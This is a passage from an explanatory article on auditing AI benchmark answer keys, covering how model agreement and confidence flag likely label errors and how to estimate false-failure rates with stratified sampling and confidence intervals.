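Guo did find a similar pattern in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the key. Guo called a key disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. Keys were disputed for 19% of all questions, a median of 44% of the questions that a given model failed, and 66% of those that all six models failed. The curve's average error was only 1.6 points, but a disputed key is a sign that people disagree and may still be correct.

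### Benchmarks that already consist of failures

Some benchmark builders keep only the items that existing models fail, so the benchmark can start out with a high key-error rate. ImageNet-Hard contains images that one model failed to classify under any of 324 crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,464 ImageNet-Hard images to images for which relabelling had reached a decision, and found that 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, the builders also required current models to fail the questions.

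Checking the items by hand afterwards can undo the effect. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear images of a single object from those the classifier got wrong. An annotator working for Guo reviewed 200 of the selected images without seeing any model outputs and couldn't decide on 60. Of the other 140, the annotator judged 10% to have wrong labels (95% interval 5% to 16%), about the same as for ImageNet as a whole. The share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the undecided images.

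The same thing seems to have happened with AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models. Its keys are disputed less often than those of VQA v2 (10.5% compared with 19.2%). After seeing the result, Guo suggested that this is because the builders removed questions that annotators considered invalid.

### When every model gives the same other answer

Yue and Vance's December 2026 preprint on MMLU is a good test of the strictest rule. All twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the same answer against the key on only 69 questions (1.3%). The key was wrong on at least 63 of these (91%), a much higher share than on Guo's all-66 list.

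The difference probably comes partly from requiring the same answer, and partly from current models getting few sound MMLU questions wrong. A classifier choosing among 1,000 classes can be wrong in many ways, and some of the 66 classifiers are quite old.

The capture share was only 40%. MMLU-Redux, the expert re-annotation of part of MMLU that *Are We Done with MMLU?* introduced, had already corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted 34 of these. On each of the other 51, at least one model matched the wrong key or differed from the rest. With twelve models, this can happen often even if each is usually right. If each independently gave the right answer on 93% of wrongly keyed questions, all twelve would do so on only 42%.

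The study also found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not corrected. If the 40% applies to key errors in general, the 63 confirmed errors are part of a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This assumes that the experts were equally likely to notice an error whether or not the models would contradict it. But experts and models probably both catch blatant errors more easily, in which case the 40% would be too high for key errors in general and the 158 too low.

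Agreement among a few models is much weaker evidence. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied the rule to three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key, though on 17 of these only two models gave readable answers. The paper treats the 134 questions only as possible key errors, because when two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected by chance.

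So requiring all models to give the same other answer, rather than just to disagree with the key, may remove few of the sound items. In *From Small to Large*, the AI auditor's objection to the key stood in 65 (61%) of the 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed, and in 59 (63%) of the 94 on which at least eight of them also agreed on one other answer. Requiring agreement barely raised the share of defective items, and it lost six of the 65. It would have removed more questions if the models had disagreed with one another more often.

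The auditor rated the key as wrong or outdated in only 19 of the 65 upheld objections, or 18% of the 107 questions. A medical question that every model misses is therefore worth reviewing, but on this evidence the misses alone don't justify changing the key.

Every model can also fail a question because of how the test was run. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and manually reviewed every question on which at most one model matched the key. Allowing one exception is sensible because a question with a wrong key still gets reviewed if one model happens to match it.

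The review found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One question asked for the names of three sampling methods, and the key swapped the first two. Some other questions on the list were difficult or depended on an image. Others needed a result from an earlier question, which the models never received because McGee and colleagues presented each question separately. The paper describes the procedure as verifying all the answer keys, but nobody rechecked a key that two or more models had matched.

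### Reviewing everything that any model misses

Vendrow and colleagues took the opposite approach for what they call *platinum* benchmarks, which are existing benchmarks revised so that a perfect score is possible. They gave each question to several leading models and manually inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected the key when the question was sound but the recorded answer was wrong, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several plausible answers.

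They expected a wrong key to make models disagree with the key, and a badly written question to make them disagree with each other. The any-model rule catches both kinds of defect if at least one model disagrees with the key. The medical results fit this expectation. Outright wrong keys made up 28% of the upheld objections on questions that every model missed, but only 7% on those where the four leading models disagreed with each other.

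Vendrow and colleagues examined 3,062 questions from fourteen benchmarks, removed 310 and corrected the answers to 26. About 11% of the questions were therefore defective, though only 8% of the defects were simply wrong answers. These counts exclude one set of questions about images, for which they had to revise all the answers because the labels follow a different format. The defect rate varied widely between benchmarks. They found no defects in two tests of logic, but removed 86 of 250 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test, and corrected another four. Many reading questions are so open-ended that nobody can list every acceptable answer.

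In the GSM8K sample, 27 of 300 questions (9%) were defective. Leading models at the time scored about 95% on the benchmark, so each would fail about 15 questions in 300. Even if all of these were defective, one model's disagreements would include only about 15 of the 27, a capture share of 56%. Using several models raises this limit because they can fail on different questions.

The any-model rule doesn't remove the ceiling entirely. Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound, because they could not catch a bad question on which every model agreed with the recorded answer. For instance, all the models might read an ambiguous question the same way its author did.

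Adding models to an any-model list can only raise the capture share, but it also lengthens the list, and weak models mostly add their own errors. In Guo's data, wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, an early classifier, and 42% of those of the most accurate classifier. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with several strong models, preferably ones that make different mistakes.

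### Which rule fits which rate

A model's false-failure share covers all of its disagreements with the key. The list of questions on which every model disagrees with the key has the highest proportion of false failures, but it leaves out every failure on which another model matched the key, and weighting can't restore them.

In the invented case with three models, each model has 640 marked failures. Suppose a model is right whenever it contradicts a wrong key, so that 160 of its 640 failures, or 25%, are false. Among the 107 items that all three models fail, the false-failure share is 96%. Reporting 96% as the share for a single model would give nearly four times the true figure. Dividing the 102 false failures among those 107 items by all 640 failures gives 16%, which is valid only as a minimum.

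A random sample from the any-model list doesn't have this problem. The list's 1,499 items include every failure of all three models, so one review can serve all three if the adjudicators judge each model's answer as well as the key. But the estimate for any single model is less precise, because only about 128 of 300 items drawn from this list would be failures of that model, compared with all 300 if the auditor had used that model's own list.

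Agreement among models can still help decide which failures to focus on. An auditor interested in one model could review all 107 failures it shares with the other two, plus a random quarter of the remaining 533. Each false failure in the first group would count once, and each one in the sample would count four times. This takes about 240 reviews instead of 640, and every marked failure still has a known chance of being selected.

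## Sampling disagreements by model confidence

Even with results from only one model, an auditor can use the model's confidence in each answer to judge which disagreements are more likely to be errors in the key. Models are usually more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. A model will therefore tend to be confident when its answer is right and the key is wrong, while many of its own mistakes come with low confidence.

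A model's high confidence in an answer marked wrong is a reason to expect a false failure, though the error may be in the grader rather than the answer key. A model can also be completely confident in a popular misconception. Confidence helps an auditor decide how to sample the disagreements, but someone still has to judge them.

### Measuring confidence

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the *option probability* is the probability of the letter the model chose. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

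The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five models on four datasets fixed and measured their probabilities after different prompts. After the bare question, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time on average, barely better than chance. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, this rose to 76%. An auditor should therefore measure the probabilities using the original prompt for every item.

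*Agreement across repeated runs* is the share of attempts at a question that give the same answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten attempts. This measure works for models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities, but the extra attempts cost money.

*Vote share across models* is the share of several models that give the same answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used it on cybersecurity benchmarks, flagging a question if at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same option and that option differed from the key. An automated verifier checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It judged the key wrong on 238 (23.8%), the key right on 653, and both the key and the models wrong on another 16, and it was uncertain about 91. The 23.8% is far below the 91% in Yue and Vance's study, where all twelve models had to agree.

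*Stated confidence* is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full response, then gives a score from 0 to 100. In a variant called P(True), the model judges whether the proposed answer is true, and the researchers use the probability it assigns to "true". Stated confidence is easy to collect but can be nearly useless for sorting. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

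Reviewers can also select items by how little probability the models give to the recorded answer. Guo ranked the ImageNet images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Guo then took the lowest-ranked images, matching the number of images for which all 66 classifiers disagreed with the recorded label. The recorded label was wrong for 58% of the lowest-ranked images and 61% of the images on which all 66 disagreed with it, and the two sets had 77% of their images in common. A ranking is practical because an auditor can cut it off at any length. Confident learning, a method of detecting label errors, also starts from such probabilities.

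### What happens if the confidence is miscalibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Many models are overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, and found that every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy, by up to 59.6 percentage points.

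An auditor can't read the false-failure share off the confidence scores, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, so that 950 are correct and 50 are wrong, and that 2% of the keys are wrong. About 19 of the correct answers are then marked wrong, as are nearly all of the 50 wrong answers. Only about 28% of the disagreements are false failures, because calibration describes all of the model's answers, while the disagreements include most of its mistakes and few of its correct answers.

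Using confidence only to sort the items avoids this problem. The auditor divides the disagreements into groups by confidence, called *strata*, draws a random sample from each at its own known rate, and weights the results by stratum size. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, because it relies only on the random draws and the known sampling rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested this by simulating 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, and the average estimate was very close to the model's actual accuracy of 80.54%. Those audits estimated accuracy over all answers, but the same reasoning applies to the share of false failures among disagreements.

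Poor confidence scores make the estimate less precise. Strata help only if the false-failure share differs between them, and if the scores carry no information, each stratum is a random slice of the list. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this by shuffling the automatic scores they used to form strata. They sampled each stratum in proportion to its size, and shuffling raised the average error to about what it would have been without score strata. An auditor who samples this way therefore risks little by trying a doubtful confidence measure.

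### Confident disagreements in four datasets

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured how often labels are wrong when models confidently disagree with them. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. GPT-4 and PaLM2 labelled each example under four prompts. The ensemble's answer was the label with the higher average probability across models and prompts, and that average was its confidence.

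Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the ensemble disagreed with the original label, whatever the confidence and without seeing either label. Since there were only two possible labels, a wrong original label meant that the ensemble was right. The last column, derived from the two before it, is therefore the ensemble's false-failure share:

| Dataset | Text to be checked | Ensemble disagrees | Original label wrong | False-failure share (derived) |
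|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims based on Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The label-error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums for these samples, because the researchers kept the original label whenever the ensemble agreed with it.

The published version by Nahum and colleagues divides the disagreements into five confidence bands, from 0.5–0.65 up to 0.99–1. The experts tended to side with the ensemble more often when its confidence was higher. Above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, compared with about 46% of all disputed labels. The bands contain similar numbers of examples, which suggests that below 95%, at most about a third of the disputed labels were wrong, but these made up as much as 40% of all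 the label errors found. An audit limited to the most confident disagreements could have missed them.

The relationship between confidence and label errors also depends on the model and the labels. The researchers analysed two smaller models separately, and the relationship was clearer for Llama 3 than for Mistral. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, crowd workers' ratings stood in for the original labels. The experts were closer to the models than to the crowd workers in every confidence band. When labels are that poor, a disagreement suggests a label error even if the model's confidence is low.

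The study's accuracy figures are now of historical interest. GPT-4's score rose from 73% to 83% once the labels were corrected. Two smaller models trained on the original labels scored the same or lower after the correction, probably because they had learned some of the labels' mistakes.

### The stratified estimate

Let stratum h contain D_h of the D disagreements. The auditor reviews n_h of them at random and finds f_h false failures. The estimate is

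estimated false-failure share = sum over strata of (D_h / D) × (f_h / n_h)

The overall estimate is the average of the false-failure shares in the strata's samples, weighted by each stratum's share of all disagreements. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives the same result. An item in stratum h has a chance n_h / D_h of being reviewed, so each false failure found there counts as D_h / n_h false failures.

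In the running example, the auditor reviews 60 of the 150 high-confidence disagreements and 60 of the 350 low-confidence ones, and finds 42 and 9 false failures:

| Stratum | Disagreements | Reviewed | False failures found | Share | Each counts as | Estimated false failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 150 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 2.5 | 105 |
| Low confidence | 350 | 60 | 9 | 15% | 5.83 | 52.5 |
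| Total | 500 | 120 | 51 | | | 157.5 |

The estimated false-failure share is 157.5 / 500, or 31.5%. Dividing the 51 false failures by the 120 reviews without weighting would give 42.5%, which is too high because confident disagreements make up half of the sample but only 30% of the list. Reviewing only confident disagreements and applying the result to the whole list would give 70%, more than twice the weighted estimate.

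In the example, the model was confident in an estimated 105 of the 157.5 false failures (67%) and 45 of the 342.5 genuine failures (13%), so confidence is about five times as common among the false failures. Among all disagreements, the odds of a false failure are 157.5 to 342.5, or 0.46. Among confident disagreements, the odds are about five times as high, at about 2.3, which corresponds to the 70% in the table.

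Forgetting the weights can greatly change the estimate in real audits too. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A language model classified each task twice by whether its materials were consistent, and its two classifications agreed for 1,400 tasks. Reviewers rechecked 90 of these, sampling 3.5% of the tasks classified as consistent and 17% to 40% of those in each inconsistent category. They found two wrong classifications, both in a category where they had reviewed 25 of 149 tasks. The unweighted error rate is 2 / 90, or 2.2%. With the weights, each error counts as about six, which gives about 12 errors in 1,400, or 0.85%.

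### Dividing the reviews between strata

The equal split of 60 and 60 isn't the most precise way to use 120 reviews. The variance of the stratified estimate is

sum over strata of (D_h / D)² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/D_h)

where S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts in stratum h, counting a false failure as 1 and a genuine failure as 0. If a share r of the stratum is false, S_h is very nearly √(r(1 − r)). It is largest, at 0.5, when half of the disagreements are false failures, and falls to 0.22 when the share is 5% or 95%.

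Only the 1/n_h part depends on how the auditor divides the reviews. One more review in stratum h lowers the variance by roughly (D_h / D)² × S_h² / n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first would improve the estimate. At the best allocation it must therefore be the same in every stratum, so D_h × S_h / n_h must be the same too. With n reviews in total, this gives

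n_h = n × D_h × S_h / (sum of D_k × S_k over all strata)

The auditor should sample each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule, called *Neyman allocation*, to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. If the standard deviations are equal, the rule becomes *proportional allocation*, in which each stratum's share of the reviews equals its share of the disagreements.

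In the running example, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.36. Multiplying by the stratum sizes gives about 69 and 125, so Neyman allocation assigns 43 reviews to the confident disagreements and 77 to the others. The table compares the designs, assuming the shares of 70% and 15% hold in each. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.

| Design with 120 reviews | High confidence | Low confidence | False failures found, on average | Standard error (points) |
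|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 36 | about 84 | 38 | 3.7 |
| Equal split | 60 | 60 | 51 | 3.3 |
| Proportional allocation | 36 | 84 | 38 | 3.1 |
| Neyman allocation | 43 | 77 | 42 | 3.1 |

A simple random sample would need about 153 reviews to match the precision of proportional allocation with 120. Neyman allocation adds almost nothing here, because the two groups have similar standard deviations. It would matter more if nearly all the confident disagreements were false failures. It would then move reviews away from the confident group, since a few reviews are enough to establish that nearly all the failures in a group are false.

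The equal split works reasonably well with two strata, but it can do badly when there are several strata and most of the items fall into one. In the simulated audits of GPT-5.5, the typical error with 200 reviews was 4.56 points with an equal split, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. The model gave most of its answers with high confidence, so an equal split assigned too many reviews to small strata.

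Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviation within each group, which nobody knows before the review. Guessing these values from the confidence scores is risky. Suppose the auditor in the running example assumes that 98% of the confident disagreements are false failures, because the model was 98% confident, and that half of the others are. The rule then assigns only 13 reviews to the confident group. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 4.3 points, which is worse than with a simple random sample.

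Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they used automatic scores to allocate human reviews of 19 question-answering systems. The reviewers judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Compared with proportional allocation, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one system. Scores in that system's highest-scoring stratum were close to 1, so the score-based allocation cut the stratum's reviews from 25 to five, although reviewers accepted only 77% of the answers there. When the researchers made the scores artificially more confident, the error increased in 26 of 27 tests.

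Another option is to estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reviews ten items per stratum and uses the results to allocate the remaining reviews. To avoid bias, it counts each pilot item once and uses only the second sample to estimate the share among the items outside the pilot. Pooling the two samples lets the pilot's results influence how much weight they receive, which caused a bias of up to 1.83 points in the tests by Liu and colleagues. However, the unbiased method's mean squared error was about 19% higher than that of a single proportional sample, even when the pilot didn't change the allocation.

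Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, and their results support this. Proportional allocation requires no pilot and no guesses about the strata's standard deviations, and it captures most of the available gain when those standard deviations are similar.

### Choosing the strata

The auditor should fix the boundaries between strata before anyone adjudicates an item, which is possible because the confidence scores of all the disagreements are already known. An auditor who moves a boundary afterwards to separate the false failures from the genuine ones will partly be fitting chance patterns in the sample, and the estimated standard error will be too small. Stopping the review of a stratum because it has already produced many false failures is a similar mistake, since the results then affect the sample size.

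Boundaries at round numbers such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% often work poorly because confidence scores bunch together. If a model gave near-maximum confidence in 450 of 500 disagreements, only 50 would be left for all the lower strata. Dividing the ranked list into groups of similar size avoids this unless too many scores are tied. In that case, the auditor can use a measure that varies more, such as agreement across repeated runs. The auditor can also merge neighbouring strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* merges them until each contains at least 25 outputs.

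Using too many strata can make the estimate less accurate. In one test by Liu and colleagues, 100 reviews were spread across 40 strata, 30 of which received only two reviews each. Halving the number of score bands made the estimate more accurate. For an audit with 100 or 200 reviews, two to five strata seem sensible.

A stratum with no disagreements doesn't affect the estimate, since its weight is zero. Leaving a stratum that contains disagreements unreviewed is a serious problem, because the sample then provides no information about that part of the list. If the auditor in the running example reviewed none of the 350 low-confidence disagreements, anywhere from none to all of them could be false failures. With an estimated 105 false failures in the confident group, the overall share could be anywhere from 21% to 91%.

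Finding no false failures in a small sample doesn't show that a stratum has none. Ding and Wu found no errors in four of their five categories, but the largest of these had only 40 reviews for 1,134 tasks, so they declined to treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

### Finding errors or estimating their rate

An auditor who wants to repair the answer key has good reason to review the most confident disagreements first. In the running example, 120 reviews of confident disagreements would find about 84 false failures, compared with 38 under proportional allocation. But the auditor still wouldn't know what share of the whole list is false failures. For the same reason, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* does not extrapolate its 23.8% to the full benchmarks.

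An auditor with a large enough budget can combine the two aims. Reviewing all 150 confident disagreements and a random 60 of the others takes 210 reviews and finds about 114 false failures. The confident group then adds no sampling error, and the standard error is about 3.0 points. Allocating the same 210 reviews in proportion to stratum size would lower the standard error to about 2.1 points but find only about 66 false failures. An auditor who mainly wants to repair the key might well accept the larger standard error.

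## Confidence intervals for the estimated rates

The 31.5% in the running example comes from 120 reviews, and another random 120 would have given a somewhat different figure. If we repeatedly drew random samples from the same 500 disagreements and calculated a *95% confidence interval* from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The true value is the share of false failures that the same adjudicators would report if they reviewed all 500.

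The interval therefore accounts only for sampling error. If the adjudicators tend to accept wrong answers, it will be centred on a value that is too high, and more reviews will only narrow it around that value. It also leaves out uncertainty about the 4,500 agreements and variation between runs of the model.

The errors a confidence interval leaves out can be larger than the interval itself. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found that for 20.2% of MMStar questions (95% interval 18.2% to 22.3%), its three models' average accuracy was exactly the same with the image as without it. Leaving out one model changed the figure to 25.5%, 27.9% or 34.4%, depending on which model was dropped. All three values are outside the interval because it accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of models.

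### Intervals for one stratum

Suppose an auditor reviews n disagreements from one stratum and finds f false failures, so that the estimated share is r = f/n. The simplest interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The normal interval assumes that estimates scatter around the true share in a bell curve, and it calculates their spread from the estimated share. Both approximations are poor when the sample is small or the share is close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, calculated such intervals for a 20-question test of tool use. Some extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width. In their simulations with 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

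The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by working backwards from each possible true share. It keeps a share if the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error which that share would produce. With z = 1.96, the limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true share at which an auditor would find f or more false failures only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the share at which they would find f or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If f is zero, the lower limit is zero.

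| False failures found | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 60 | 6.0% to 24.0% | 8.1% to 26.1% | 7.1% to 26.6% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |

The choice of method matters little for the low-confidence stratum of the running example, where the count is 9 of 60. With a count of 1 of 20, the normal interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a share, and its upper limit is nine percentage points lower than the Wilson interval's.

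Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, since Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for a single proportion with fewer than 100 items. Clopper–Pearson is still reasonable for an auditor who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%.

Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, used a Wilson interval for the share of defective questions in a benchmark on British public health guidance. They manually reviewed a random 800 of its roughly 8,000 questions and estimated that 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid (4.1% to 7.3%). Most of the defective questions had a second option as good as the recorded one, and models still matched the key on about 60% of the invalid questions, so the interval does not estimate the rate of false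 failures.

These formulas assume the stratum is infinite. Reviewing 60 of 350 disagreements leaves only 290 unknown, so the true uncertainty is a little smaller than they imply. An approximate correction replaces n in the Wilson formula with n / (1 − n/D_h), where D_h is the size of the stratum. For the low-confidence stratum, this gives 72 instead of 60, and the interval narrows to between 8.6% and 25.0%.

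### The interval for the whole list

For the weighted estimate over all strata, the auditor puts the sample results into the variance formula used to compare allocations. The estimate of S_h² is r(1 − r) × n_h/(n_h − 1), with r the share found in that stratum:

- High confidence: 0.3² × 0.2136 × (1/60 − 1/150) = 0.00019
- Low confidence: 0.7² × 0.1297 × (1/60 − 1/350) = 0.00088

The sum is 0.00107, and its square root, the standard error, is 3.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is 31.5% plus or minus 6.4 points, or about 25% to 38%. This corresponds to 157.5 plus or minus 32 questions, or about 126 to 190 false failures.

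Subtracting 1/150 and 1/350 applies the *finite-population correction*, which accounts for the part of each stratum that the auditor has reviewed. Without it, the standard error would be 3.7 points and the interval would be 24% to 39%.

This is still a normal interval, so it has some of the weaknesses described above. An alternative is to build the interval from the Wilson limits of the strata. For the lower limit, the auditor takes the distance from each stratum's estimate down to its lower Wilson limit, multiplies it by the stratum's weight, squares the results, adds them and subtracts the square root of the sum from the overall estimate. For the upper limit, the auditor uses the distances up to the upper Wilson limits and adds the square root instead. In the running example this gives about 26% to 39%, close enough to the simpler interval that either would do.

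The model has 4,500 agreements with the answer key and between 126 and 190 false failures, so if every agreement is correct, its corrected accuracy is between 92.5% and 93.8%. The false-failure rate, the share of correct answers marked wrong, is between 2.7% and 4.0%. The accuracy interval is only 1.3 points wide, compared with 13 for the share of disagreements that are false failures, because disagreements make up a tenth of the benchmark.

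That narrow interval can make the result look more certain than it is. If the agreements included 130 shared errors, both limits would fall by 2.6 points, to 89.9% and 91.2%, and the interval would include the recorded accuracy of 90%. Calculating an interval for the shared errors requires reviewing a sample of the agreements.

### When the sample contains no false failures

If an auditor finds no false failures in a stratum, the variance formula gives that stratum a variance of zero, as if the auditor had reviewed all of it. The *rule of three* gives a more sensible upper limit. If the true share of false failures is r, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no false failures in 60 reviews, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 5%. This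 limit is one-sided, so it is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval.

In the running example, 5% of the 350 low-confidence disagreements would be about 17 false failures, or 3.5 percentage points of the overall share. The standard formula would leave out this entire contribution.

The rule also explains why Ding and Wu were right not to treat their 0.85% error rate as an upper limit. Their largest category had no errors in 40 reviews, so its upper limit is 7.5%, or about 85 tasks, far more than the 12 or so errors they estimated for all categories together. They would have needed 300 reviews without an error to bring the limit below 1%.

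### New questions of the same kind

Reviewing every disagreement removes the sampling error. If adjudicators reviewed all 500 and found 157 false failures, the share for that run would be 31.4%. It would need no confidence interval for sampling, though the adjudicators' own mistakes could still make it wrong.

A benchmark builder may instead want to know what to expect from new questions written in the same way. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from *generalized accuracy*. Executive Gov explains generalized accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar questions. The 500 disagreements are only a sample from that population, so even the rate from the full review has a Wilson interval, from 27% to 36%.

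An auditor who has reviewed only 120 of the 500 questions must account for both stages of sampling by adding their variances. The standard error is 3.3 points from the reviews and 2.1 points from the 500 questions, or 3.9 points combined. The interval for new questions is therefore about 24% to 39%. This calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which is often untrue.

### Questions that share a source of error

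A *cluster* is a group of items that tend to be right or wrong together because they share a reading passage, a code repository or a template. A misprint in one passage can make the keys wrong for all the questions about it. Answers from several runs or models on the same item also form a cluster, since a wrong key affects them all. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual size.

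Clusters don't invalidate the interval if the auditor draws individual disagreements at random and wants the share for that fixed list. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) covers this setting, where the items are fixed and only the order of drawing is random. The interval does need to account for clusters if the auditor draws whole passages, or wants to generalise to new passages or repositories.

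Suppose an auditor reviews five disagreements from each of 20 randomly chosen passages. In six passages all five are false failures, and in the other 14 none are. The share is 30 of 100, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points. But the auditor has really learned about 20 passages, not 100 independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues give a correction that they credit to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

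clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × sum of (yᵢ − r)(yⱼ − r)

Here y is 1 for a false failure and 0 for a genuine one, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to have the same verdict, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. In the example, the variance rises from 0.0021 to 0.0105, so the standard error is 10.2 percentage points, the same as for 20 independent items.

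The *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. To account for the clustering of items within passages, the auditor draws 20 passages with replacement from the original 20, keeps all the items of each passage drawn, and recalculates the share. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example it runs from about 10% to 50%. Resampling the 100 items separately would give about 21% to 39%, which is much too narrow.

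Bootstrap intervals are unreliable for small samples. If none of 60 reviewed items is a false failure, every resample also has none, and the interval contains only zero. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. When items are clustered, the number of clusters matters more than the number of items. In simulations of clustered questions by Bowyer and colleagues, even the corrected formula gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between clusters had the right coverage throughout.

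If the auditor knows which groups are likely to differ and can sample all of them, treating them as strata is better. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of documents sorted by type, found wrong labels on 31% of the letters but only 1.5% of the résumés. Sampling every document type separately would remove that difference from the sampling error, whereas it would be the main source of error if the auditor drew only a few types at random.

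### Stopping when the result looks settled

All the intervals so far require the auditor to fix the number of reviews in advance. An auditor may instead calculate the interval after every batch and stop once it looks narrow enough or excludes some value of interest. The 95% guarantee then no longer holds, because each calculation is another chance to get an interval that misses the true value. If an auditor calculates ten intervals at equal steps during a long review, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%, not 5%. An auditor who stops at a striking result is especially likely to stop at one of these misses.

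Stopping when the interval is narrow has a similar problem. If the first 15 reviews find no false failures, the normal-approximation interval has zero width, so the auditor would stop with an estimate of zero.

An auditor who wants only one interim look can simply plan it in advance and use 97.5% intervals at both the interim and final looks. The chance that either interval misses the true rate is then at most 5%, and the intervals are about 14% wider than 95% intervals.

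A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can therefore check the interval after every review and stop at any time, for any reason. In a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the auditor starts with a probability for every possible number of false failures on the list and updates the probabilities after each review. The auditor removes a number from the interval once its probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. The 95% guarantee holds even if the starting probabilities were badly wrong, and the interval shrinks to a single number once the auditor has reviewed the whole list.

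This freedom makes the interval wider. Suppose the auditor draws 120 of the 500 disagreements by simple random sampling and finds 38 false failures. If the calculation starts from equal probabilities, the interval extends about 12 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 7 for an ordinary interval.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, reduce this price with a method called ATLAS. They developed it for wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners may receive payments based on the species recorded and experts must check the labels. ATLAS works as follows:

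1. It divides the records into strata by submitted label and, for the Kenyan data, by camera station, because errors there bunch by station.
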